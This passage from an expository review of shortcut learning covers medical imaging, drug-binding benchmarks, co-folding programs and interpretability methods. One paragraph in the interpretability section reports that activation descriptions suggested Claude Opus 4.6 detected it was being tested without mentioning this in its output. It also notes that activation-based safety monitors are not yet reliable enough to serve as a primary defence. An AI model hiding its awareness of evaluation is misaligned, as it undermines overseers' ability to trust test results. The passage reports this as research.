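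*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) notes that a review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable models, and names misleading cues as a major reason. Collecting data carefully seems to help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) tested four COVID-19 data sets for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images. It found both in COVIDx, a public collection that computer scientists had assembled, and neither in three collections that medical professionals had curated. *RoentMod* (March 2026) describes software that automates some of the work of altering images. It makes synthetic changes to chest X-rays to find misleading cues and correct the models that use them.

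Hiding part of an image is a less reliable test for a misleading cue when the cue is in the same place as the disease. *Mask of Truth*, a 2025 study, covered different regions of medical images and measured the effect on accuracy. The results for chest X-rays gave strong evidence that networks used irrelevant regions. The results for photographs of eyes with glaucoma revealed no problem, but a network can still use the wrong feature within the right region, as the researchers warn. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 toolkit for detecting such cues, lists a well-known example in which some networks detected a collapsed lung from the chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat it. Such a network may miss patients who have not yet been treated.

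### Beer and refried beans in knee X-rays

Researchers can also expose misleading cues by training a network to predict information that the image should not contain. In 2024 Brandon Hill, Peter Schilling and colleagues at Dartmouth Health, an American hospital group, trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients drank beer and whether they avoided refried beans. The networks did so with moderate accuracy. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a 2026 article on the language of AI, reports the result for refried beans.

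Knee X-rays do not show what people eat or drink, but diets may differ between clinics' patients. Algorithms that seemed to predict beer drinking from these X-rays often relied on confounders such as differences in X-ray equipment or markers of the clinical site, according to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*. The researchers had only marginal success in removing these cues because the networks then picked up other hidden patterns. A network could even learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. In a separate paper, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) warn that similar cues can affect predictions of how patients will fare, and recommend preparing the images more carefully.

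*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes these tasks as impossible for a model with any real understanding, which is probably an overstatement. Networks can often estimate age, sex and body size from medical images, and all three are related to what people eat and drink, so a model that understood knees perfectly might still guess slightly better than chance. The result is better seen as a benchmark for other predictions from knee X-rays. If a network predicts a serious outcome no better than it predicts beer drinking, its accuracy is weak evidence that the joint itself contains the relevant information.

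### Sex in retinal photographs

Predicting a patient's sex from the retina looked just as suspicious at first, because eye doctors knew of no cue that would allow it. In 2020, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues noted in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated the result of Poplin's team, an AUC of 0.97. Other groups have since replicated it with lower AUCs. The network that clinicians fitted to British photographs in 2021 had an AUC of 0.93. The same year, Munk, Kurmann and colleagues reported in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* an AUC of 0.80 for 135,667 photographs from a mixed group of eye patients, whose diseases may have made the task harder.

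Munk and colleagues also got an AUC of 0.90 from three-dimensional optical coherence tomography scans, which use light to image the layers of the retina. The cue is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of colour photography.

The original data also gave the network much less opportunity to use the source of an image. Men made up 44.9% of the patients in one of Poplin and colleagues' two sources and 39.2% in the other, so a photograph's source was almost useless for predicting the patient's sex, whereas in the COVID-19 data it revealed the diagnosis. The British photographs also all came from the same model of camera. The American ones came from several models at many clinics, so the clinic could have had a small effect there, but the AUC was the same in both sets.

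Attempts to explain the cue have only partly succeeded. Three ophthalmologists examined 100 heat maps for Poplin's team and agreed that the maps highlighted the optic disc in 78% of cases, the blood vessels in 71% and no specific structure in 50%. Betzler, Yang and colleagues compared photographs of different parts of the retina in *Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning* (2021), using 172,170 images from Singapore. *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters* (2024) examined whether an index of how male or female a retina looks is related to height or eye length. Men are taller and have longer eyes on average, so part of the cue may be size.

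A network that can detect sex and age can also use them to predict other things. Poplin's team used retinal photographs to predict heart attacks and similar events within five years, with an AUC of 0.70. Predictions from five facts a nurse could record (age, sex, blood pressure, body mass index and smoking) had an AUC of 0.72, and adding the network's prediction raised this only to 0.73. The uncertainty is large because the patients tested had only 105 events, but the network may have predicted heart disease mainly by detecting age and other known risk factors.

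### Binding predictions without the protein

Many drugs work by attaching to a protein, and chemists call a small molecule that does this a ligand. To save laboratory time, chemists use computers to rank many molecules by how likely each is to bind. DUD-E, a popular data set for developing models that do this ranking, covers 102 target proteins. It contains 22,886 molecules that are active against one of these proteins and over a million decoys, which are presumed inactive. The decoys were chosen to have similar physical properties to the active molecules but different structures.

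Chen, Cruz and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden bias in the DUD-E dataset leads to misleading performance*, trained a separate neural network for each protein. The input was a three-dimensional grid showing the atoms of the protein and of a molecule placed in its binding site. The average AUC on held-out molecules was 0.98. They then ran two partial-input tests:

- They trained new networks with the whole protein replaced by a single dummy atom. The average AUC was again 0.98, and for a typical protein the two scores differed by 0.001.
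- They kept the original networks and replaced the protein only in the test cases. The average AUC was still 0.98, with a typical difference of 0.0006.

The first test shows that a network can predict accurately from the molecule alone. The original networks might still have relied on the protein, and the second test shows whether they did.

These results are less surprising than they look. Each network was trained and tested on a single protein, so information about that protein was the same for every molecule and couldn't help tell them apart. A program had also positioned each molecule by fitting it into the real protein, so even the networks that weren't given the protein had indirect information about its shape. In a more convincing experiment, Chen and colleagues trained networks on ten proteins and tested them on the other 92, where knowing the protein should matter. The average AUC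 was 0.80 whether or not the networks were given the protein.

Two features of the data explain most of the accuracy. The active molecules for a protein often resemble one another, because chemists develop drugs in series. The decoys are also easy to recognise, because DUD-E excludes the 75% of candidates most similar to each active molecule, to avoid including any that might bind. A method that classifies each molecule by its most similar neighbours, without any information about the protein or the molecule's position, had an AUC above 0.90 for 97 of the 102 proteins.

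To separate the two effects, Chen and colleagues replaced the decoys in the test sets with molecules that are active against other proteins. The table gives the average AUC for networks trained without the protein:

| Protein in the test | Original decoys | Other proteins' active molecules as decoys |
|---|---|---|
| The one the network was trained for | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| One with a similar function | 0.84 | 0.68 |
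| One with a different function | 0.62 | 0.50 |

For unrelated proteins, the networks did better than chance with the original decoys but no better than chance with the new ones, so they had been relying on patterns in how the original decoys were selected. The 0.93 in the first row comes instead from the resemblance between molecules that bind to the same protein. That resemblance is real, and a chemist could use it to find more molecules of a familiar type, but it would be little help in finding a new type of drug.

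A 2022 review, *Scoring Functions for Protein-Ligand Binding Affinity Prediction Using Structure-based Deep Learning*, repeats a recommendation to test models given only the ligand or only the protein. Like the random codes in the reaction-yield dispute, these models show how accurate predictions can be without the information they are supposed to depend on.

### Near-copies in the test data

Other models predict how tightly a ligand binds, not just whether it does. Researchers usually train them on PDBbind, a collection of about 19,000 measured protein–ligand complexes, and test them on a benchmark called CASF. In *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025) compared the two and found that 49% of the test complexes had a close match in the training data, with a similar protein, a similar ligand in a similar position,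 and similar binding strength.

They first tried a method with no model of binding, which averages the binding strengths of the five training complexes most similar to a test complex. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.72 with the measurements, competitive with some published neural networks. They then removed 4% of the training complexes because they were too similar to test complexes, and another 7.8% because they were too similar to one another, and retrained several models. The table gives root-mean-square errors on the 285 complexes of the 2016 benchmark. One unit is a tenfold difference in binding strength.

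| Method | Original training data | Filtered training data |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five most similar complexes | 1.52 | 1.65 |
| Pafnucy, a neural network from 2018 | 1.05 | 1.48 |
| GEMS, the team's own network | 1.22 | 1.31 |
| GEMS without the protein | 1.42 | 1.57 |

After the filtering, Pafnucy's typical error grew from about elevenfold to thirtyfold. GenScore, a more recent network, lost much less accuracy and had an error of 1.36. Graber and colleagues wanted to retrain more of the leading models, but most lacked public code, training instructions or data, so it is unknown how many others owe their scores to near-copies.

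Filtering also made GEMS more accurate on the test complexes that had never had a close match in the training data, which were about half of the total. Its error on these was 1.37 when trained on the filtered data and 1.48 when trained on the larger original set, apparently because the near-copies had led it to memorise.

GEMS is the best evidence in this study that a network can predict binding strength without near-copies. Graber and colleagues also suggest that its predictions rest on a genuine understanding of protein–ligand interactions, because they became "very inaccurate" without the protein. The figures support a weaker claim, since including the protein reduced the error by about 0.20 with the original data and 0.26 with the filtered data, only a slightly larger contribution. A network could also benefit from the protein by recognising its family, without representing how the two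 molecules interact. The team also redesigned GEMS substantially after an early version did poorly on the filtered data. If they chose between designs using scores on these 285 complexes, the final score is somewhat optimistic.

Stricter divisions of the data have become more common. In *Leak Proof PDBBind*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2024) published one that separates similar proteins and ligands. In 2026, *GRIPHIN* reported results on both that division and Graber's, and *Physical priors improve performance of structure-based binding affinity models* also used a leak-proof division.

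### Ligands that stay when their binding site is gone

In co-folding, programs such as AlphaFold3 predict the shape of a protein and the position of a ligand at the same time. On a standard test, AlphaFold3 placed about 81% of ligands within two ångströms of their true position without being told where the binding site was. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) examined whether AlphaFold3 and three similar programs (RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1) respond correctly when the binding site is destroyed.

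Their main example was CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. Eleven of the protein's amino acids touch the ATP. The researchers replaced all eleven in the input, in three different ways, and ran the programs again. They also simulated the physical movements of the atoms to estimate how often ATP would really stay in the altered site:

| Change to the eleven amino acids | ATP bound in the simulation | Predictions of the four programs |
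|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | All place ATP in the site |
| Replaced by glycine, the smallest amino acid | 42% | All keep it there |
| Replaced by phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the site | 0% | Two keep it fully inside, two move it but keep it near |
| Replaced by amino acids of very different size and polarity | 0% | All keep it there |

The first alteration is a weak test, since the simulation suggests that ATP would often remain. The other two are much stronger tests. In several predictions, atoms of the protein and the ATP overlapped, which is physically impossible.

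The programs' training data included the complex of CDK2 with ATP, so they might have memorised it. The researchers therefore repeated the test on a complex that was not in the training data, the protein MEK1 with a drug molecule. RoseTTAFold All-Atom failed to place the molecule correctly even in the original protein, but the other three programs placed it in nearly the same position before and after each change.

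Masters and colleagues then used AlphaFold3 to test the three changes on the 285 complexes of the CASF benchmark. Among high-confidence predictions, the ligand was near its original position in 78% of cases before the changes and in 42–52% afterwards. The changes therefore moved the predicted ligand in many cases, but in far too few if most of the changes would really have stopped it from binding. The simulations covered only a few proteins, so the correct percentage for the whole benchmark is unknown.

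The researchers suggest that the programs' other inputs explain this. Before predicting a structure, most of the programs search databases for related proteins and known structures. Changing eleven amino acids in a protein of about 300 probably won't change the search results, so most of the program's input still describes a protein that binds ATP.

A change in the prediction doesn't prove that the model has learned the physics either. In another test, the researchers added small chemical groups to glucose, one at a time, to weaken its binding to an enzyme. Chai-1 moved the glucose out of the binding site after the first addition, which they describe as the expected response. But in their own simulation, glucose with one added group stayed bound 81% of the time, compared with 91% for ordinary glucose. Binding collapsed only after the second addition, so Chai-1 had apparently moved the glucose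 out too early.

Later studies found similar insensitivity in the predicted shape of the protein itself. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (2026) reports that researchers could change up to 40% of a protein's amino acids, on average, before AlphaFold 3 predicted a meaningfully different fold. Few users need predictions for proteins altered this heavily, but single mutations matter in medicine. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) compared predictions with the measured effects of single mutations and found that AlphaFold 3 and the newer Boltz-2 both had limited accuracy, particularly for the mutations that disrupted the structure most.

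For ordinary proteins with new ligands, the evidence is mixed. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading programs on 2,600 complexes released after the programs' training data ended, and concluded that the programs largely memorise ligand positions. *Early-Enrichment Hit Discovery via Reversible-Work c(t) Estimation in Metadynamics (CTMD)* found that Boltz-2 picked out binding molecules best when they resembled ligands in its training data. Boltz-2 did about as well as a slow physics-based method on one protein and worse than ordinary docking software on another.

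By contrast, *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* cites encouraging results with AlphaFold2, an earlier program that predicts the structure of the protein alone. In tests on known complexes, its structures gave less accurate ligand positions than experimental structures did. But when researchers used both kinds of structure to look for new ligands, they found about as many with each, and of similar quality. *Benchmarking Protein–Ligand Cofolding Models*, an October 2026 study of kinases, the family that includes CDK2, shows that a program can put a ligand in the right place and still get other details wrong. In one example, the programs placed the ligand within 1.3 ångströms of its true position, yet most got the shape of the surrounding site wrong. A chemist can use such a prediction to see roughly where a molecule binds, but could be misled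 when redesigning the molecule to fit the site.

### Asthma in pneumonia records

The model that assigned asthmatics a lower risk of death from pneumonia had readable inputs, and doctors found the problem without removing or altering any of them. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an American project in the mid-1990s that compared methods for deciding which pneumonia patients needed to be in hospital. On one data set, neural networks had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate method in the same project produced written rules, including one that asthma lowered the risk of death. This pattern arose because asthmatics were treated more aggressively, usually by direct admission to intensive care.

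The project's researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowers risk. They could have retrained the networks without the asthma feature, although features such as wheezing might then have carried some of the same information. They worried more that the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive more intensive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The researchers chose logistic regression for use on real patients, even though it was less accurate and had learned the same asthma pattern, because they could change its weight on asthma.

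Caruana and colleagues later showed that a readable model need not be less accurate. They used records of 14,199 patients with 46 features and fitted a model of the form

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

where y is 1 if the patient died and g converts the probability of death into a risk score. Each function f_j is a curve that shows how one feature changes the score, and each f_ij covers a pair of features. The model had 46 curves and ten pairs, few enough for a doctor to look at them all. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest. It also assigned asthmatics a lower risk, but a doctor could remove that term or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk.

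A held-out test would not have prompted this repair, because the test patients had received the same intensive care. Correcting the asthma term would, if anything, make the model's score worse. Doctors caught the problem because they already knew that asthma is dangerous for someone with pneumonia. The model also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more intensive care, but said that someone would have to investigate before changing those terms. Researchers could find the suspicious terms by reading the model, but they needed information about how hospitals had treated the patients to explain them.

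Whether the asthma term needs repair depends on how the model is used. In a 2022 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana called the unrepaired model good for health insurers. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the care they normally receive, and asthmatics who receive that care are at lower risk.

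## What inspecting a trained model can show

Doctors could see how asthma affected the model's predictions because Caruana's team had built the model with a separate curve for each feature. Most accurate predictors lack such curves, so analysts apply other methods after training to estimate how much each feature matters. They may want to know whether a feature changes the model's predictions or whether it changes the real-world outcome. Inspecting the model gives direct evidence only about its predictions, and the common methods can mislead even about those.

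### Importance to the model and importance in the world

The simplest method is permutation importance. The analyst measures the model's error on test cases, shuffles one feature's values among those cases, and measures the error again. The importance of feature j is the increase:

$$I_j = E\big[L(Y, f(X^{(j)}))\big] - E\big[L(Y, f(X))\big]$$

Here f is the model, L measures its error, and X⁽ʲ⁾ is the data with feature j shuffled. The model is not refitted, so the result shows how much this particular model's accuracy depends on the feature.

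Shapley values, an idea from game theory, divide a single prediction among the features. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of death for the average patient. For one patient, filling in her age raises the prediction to 14%, filling in only her blood pressure raises it to 12%, and filling in both raises it to 20%. If age comes first, it adds 4 points and blood pressure adds 6. If blood pressure comes first, it adds 2 points and age adds 8. The Shapley value is the average over the possible orders, so age gets 6 points and blood pressure gets 4. For p features, the formula is

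$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{p!} \sum_{\text{orders}} \big[v(\text{features up to and including } j) - v(\text{features before } j)\big]$$

where v is the average prediction when the analyst fills in only the features in the brackets. With 30 features there are over a billion possible sets to fill in, so software usually samples some of the orders.

Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) show in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* that Shapley values and permutation importance can give completely different results. They generated an outcome and 20 features from unrelated random numbers and fitted boosted decision trees to a small sample. The Shapley values showed that the predictions depended on the features, because the model had overfitted. Permutation importance on test data was about zero for every feature, because shuffling a useless feature does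 not reduce accuracy. Both results were correct, but an analyst who saw only the Shapley values might have thought that the features were informative.

When features are correlated, shuffling one on its own can create cases that never occur, such as a downpour on dry ground, and the model's predictions for them may be little better than guesses. The analyst can instead shuffle the feature only among otherwise similar cases, but then two features that carry the same information may both look unimportant, because neither adds much to the other. When there are many features, some may also look important by chance. If an analyst runs independent tests on 50 worthless features at the usual 5% level, the chance that at least one will look important is 92%.

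Even a perfect account of what a model uses would not reveal the causes of the outcome. Molnar and colleagues simulated data in which they knew the causes and fitted a linear regression with an R² of 0.943. To two decimal places, the weights on the features x₁ to x₅ were 0.33, 0.32, −0.33, 0.34 and 0.33. All five are about the same size, but x₃, x₄ and x₅ do not cause Y. The following equations, in which x₁, x₃ and each e are independent with variance 1, would produce almost exactly these figures:

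$$x_2 = x_1 + e_2 \qquad Y = x_1 + x_2 + e_Y$$

$$x_4 = Y + x_3 + e_4 \qquad x_5 = Y + e_5$$

In these equations, x₁ + x₂, x₄ − x₃ and x₅ are three equally noisy readings of Y. The best prediction is their average, which gives x₃ a weight of −1/3 and every other feature a weight of 1/3. Its R² is 0.944. The feature x₅ helps because it is an effect of Y. The feature x₃ has no connection with Y, but subtracting it removes noise from x₄.

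The weights would also be a poor guide to the real causes. Raising x₁ by one unit would raise Y by two units, one directly and one through x₂, but the regression gives x₁ a weight of only 1/3.

### Finding a cue that nobody suspects

Knowing what a model uses can still prevent harm if it reveals a misleading cue before the model fails. When DeGrave's team swapped the markers on chest X-rays, they already suspected that differences between image sources would matter. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether explanations would alert someone who had no such suspicion.

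They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In some training sets, they added a cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the images of one class. To check whether a network relied on the cue, they added it to images the network had assigned to other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the cue's class. They called a network "spurious" if this happened more than 85% of the time and "normal" if it happened less than 10% of the time for every cue. They therefore knew what a correct explanation should contain.

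The study compared three types of explanation:

- Feature attribution produces a map of how much each pixel influenced the prediction. The researchers tested four versions.
- Concept activation measures how strongly the prediction depends on a concept that the user has defined, such as "striped".
- Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced the prediction.

Attribution maps highlighted the hospital tag. For the hand X-rays, the maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map showing only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical and two random images score close to 0. But maps from normal networks, which ignored the tag, scored between 0.46 and 0.61. The type of map that was best at finding the tag also highlighted it most when the tag had no influence. So a highlighted tag is weak evidence that a network relies on it.

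A user who does not know about the tag may look only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps from spurious and normal networks for such images and concluded that the maps gave no clear warning. The figures are less decisive, because on the hand X-rays the maps did differ for three of the four versions, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39. However, a user would have no normal network for comparison, and the maps from two normal networks might differ just as much.

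Concept activation detected the tag and the stripes, with fewer false alarms, but missed the blur even when the researchers tested for it. It also cannot reveal a cue that nobody has thought to define as a concept. Training-point ranking put more images with the cue near the top, but only if the user started from an image that contained the cue.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some participants received a warning about possible misleading cues and others did not. The table gives the median answer, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"):

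| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both the warning and concept activation rejected the spurious model. Attribution maps and concept activation did have some effect on people without a warning, who rated the spurious model a point below the normal one. Unwarned people who saw no explanation rated both models 4. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective without a warning, which seems right as practical advice because a score of 3 would not stop anyone from using the model.

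*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives a more favorable view of some explanations. It proposes a score for comparing how well different types of explanation reveal an unknown cue. But a high score would not be enough unless users could also notice the difference without seeing a normal model's explanations.

### Reading a network's internal activations

Researchers can also study a network's activations, the numbers it calculates between the input and the prediction. Nobody assigns these numbers a meaning in advance, but researchers can train a probe, a separate model, to predict some property from them, as Liu's team did for forces and ellipses in the orbit networks. A successful probe suggests that the activations contain information about the property, although the probe may have learned to calculate the property largely by itself.

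Suppose a probe takes a language model's activations for each word and predicts whether the word is a noun, a verb or another part of speech. It could do well by memorising that "walk" is usually a verb, without using anything the language model had worked out about the sentence. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a way to measure this. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes it in two steps:

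1. Give each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech.
2. Relabel the whole text, so that every occurrence of a word has the same random label.

The researchers then train the same kind of probe on the random labels. Its accuracy on this control task shows how much it can achieve by memorising words, and the difference between the two accuracies is the selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

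A probe that scores 95% on the real task and 70% on the control task has a selectivity of 25 points. If it scored 90% on the control, its selectivity would be only 5. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks that identified parts of speech with similar accuracy. Like the random codes in the reaction-yield dispute, the control shows how accurate a model can be just by telling the items apart.

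A probe with high selectivity may still be detecting a different property that varies with the intended one. For example, a probe trained to separate true statements from false ones could do well by detecting how familiar the wording is. It would fail on unfamiliar truths and popular myths, but if the data contained few of these, neither its accuracy nor its selectivity would reveal the problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the insides of networks, therefore goes a little too far in taking high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the intended property.

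*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but a control task always gives it the same label. The best model for such a task memorises the labels and guesses the most common one for any new word. Low accuracy on a control task may therefore show that a probe is bad at memorising rather than good at reading activations.

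In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe reached 74.5% accuracy on a control task with random labels, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real labels. By this gap, called selectivity, it was the worst probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. Activations usually identify the word, which is all a probe needs to look up a random label, so control tasks are usually wrong to assume that activations contain nothing that helps with random labels.

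A control works better when researchers design it around a specific alternative explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies the effect of copying activations from a language model's written reasoning into a run in which the model answers directly. Some of the copied activations lead to the right answer, and the researchers use probes to predict which ones. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could predict success fairly well just by detecting an activation's position.

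The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled only among activations from the same position. This preserved any relationship between position and label, so the control probes could still use position to predict the labels. All 50 of the main probes did better than their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUC for one language model and 0.26 for the other. The main probes must have detected something besides position, though this control cannot show what.

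A successful probe also does not prove that the network uses the information. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes as expected.

### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain whose signals predicted the emotional content of the photographs, because the researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem. Attribution maps, probes and even some causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing.

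Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this for sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few items, called latents, from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each latent will correspond to one concept. In the main experiments, the dictionary had 64 times as many latents as there were activations, and the autoencoder used only 32 latents at a time.

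An autoencoder may have tens of thousands of latents, so researchers often use a language model to interpret them. The model reads text in which a latent is active and writes a description of the latent. It then uses the description to predict whether marked words in new examples activate the latent. If its predictions are accurate, the latent gets a high interpretability score.

Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and on copies whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings, and especially with the larger models, the latents from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained models. The autoencoders also reconstructed the activations about equally well.

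The descriptions of the random copies may have been accurate. A random network still gives each word a consistent pattern of activations, so a latent can be active for a single word, and a language model can describe that accurately. When the researchers tested this by giving each word a new random code every time it appeared, the interpretability scores fell close to chance. This is the same difference as between giving each catalyst a fixed random code and using new random numbers for every reaction.

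The latents did differ in what they responded to. In the later layers of the trained models, a typical latent was active for a wider range of words, which may mean it represented a more abstract concept. In the random copies, most latents still responded to only one or a few words. The average interpretability score does not reflect this difference.

Sparse autoencoders may still be useful despite this result. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study of chess in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that language may be a special case, because each word or concept is rare and a random network may preserve that pattern. They recommend routinely using random networks as a baseline. Méloux and colleagues go further, proposing to treat every explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty and a specific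 alternative to test it against.

### Translating activations into text

A newer method translates activations into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. The first describes activations in words, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the description has to carry information about the activations, but training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions that people would interpret correctly.

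The descriptions nevertheless became more informative during training in all three models tested. The researchers work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Some descriptions indicated that the model had detected that it was being tested, although its written output did not mention this. The researchers checked these cases with other methods, which was necessary because a fluent description can be convincing even when it is inaccurate.

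In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey explains that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on breaking networks down into components that people could understand, aiming eventually to explain their mechanisms in full. The team now gives priority to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less from reading the output. Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

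Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving practical problems and measuring the results. A complete account of how a network works is hard to get even for researchers at these two companies, who have full access to their networks' parameters and activations.

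### Patterns that people cannot see

These methods all produce something for a person to look at, and people tend to trust a model more if the result makes sense to them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) challenged the assumption that a genuinely predictive pattern has to make sense to people. They studied adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. For example, a network may classify a photograph of a dog as a cat after changes that nobody can see.

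Many researchers had regarded this as a malfunction. Ilyas's team proposed that the changes alter real but fragile patterns that help to distinguish cats from dogs. For two classes, let y be 1 or −1, and let f(x) be a feature of image x. The feature is useful if

$$E[y \cdot f(x)] \ge \rho > 0$$

and it is robust if it stays useful after the worst change δ from a set Δ of small changes:

$$E\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

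A non-robust feature helps predict the correct label, but small, deliberately chosen changes to the input can make it misleading. Ordinary training rewards only predictive usefulness, so it does not favor the robust features that people rely on.

To test whether non-robust features are enough for prediction, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in four steps:

1. Take an image, such as a photograph of a dog.
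2. Choose another class, such as "cat".
3. Change the image very slightly until an ordinary network classifies it as a cat.
4. Add the changed image to the new training set with the label "cat".

To a person, nearly every image in this set has the wrong label. The researchers trained a new network on it and tested the network on ordinary photographs with correct labels. In one version they chose the new class at random, and in the other they used a fixed rule, so that all dogs, for example, became cats. The table gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and on a set of larger photographs:

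| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Larger photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed images, random new class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed images, new class by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would be right 10% of the time. The fixed rule is the stricter test, because a network that learned the visible shapes would label ordinary dogs as cats and do worse than guessing. The network trained under this rule was 43.7% accurate, so it must have used patterns that people did not notice. Those patterns also predicted the labels of new photographs, so they cannot have been chance correlations in the training data.

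Ilyas and colleagues concluded that nobody can expect an explanation of a model to be both accurate and meaningful to people as long as the model relies on such features. An explanation that highlighted only a dog's ears and tail would be easy to understand but would omit some of the features the network used.

Li, Wang and colleagues replied in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), asking whether these patterns are useful for other ways of learning. Ilyas's team had used only supervised learning, in which a network learns from labels. Li's team also trained networks without labels. One type learned to match different versions of the same image, another to fill in hidden parts, and a third to remove noise. They then fitted a simple classifier to each network's activations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained from ordinary images.

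On CIFAR-10, non-robust features had a relative usefulness of 0.307 with the least favourable method, compared with 0.791 for robust features. In the original experiment, which used supervised learning, non-robust features scored 0.823 and robust features 0.854. Similarly, adversarial examples usually fooled networks of a different design that had learned in the same way, but rarely those that had learned in another way.

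Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning, not real features. This conclusion depends on their definition, which counts a feature as truly useful only if it works for every method they tried. The original finding that supervised networks can use these patterns to classify new photographs still stands, and even 0.307 is probably better than guessing. But the reply weakens the idea that the patterns are properties of cats and dogs that any good learner would discover.

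In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner considers what such patterns could be. Some may be less alien than they seem. Buckner describes experiments in which people shown adversarial images agreed with the network's label more often than chance, although the images were not necessarily the kind Ilyas's team had used.

The riddle in the title comes from Nelson Goodman, another philosopher. He coined "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date. People expect those emeralds to be green because "green" seems the natural category, and a network may learn categories that seem as strange to people as "grue".

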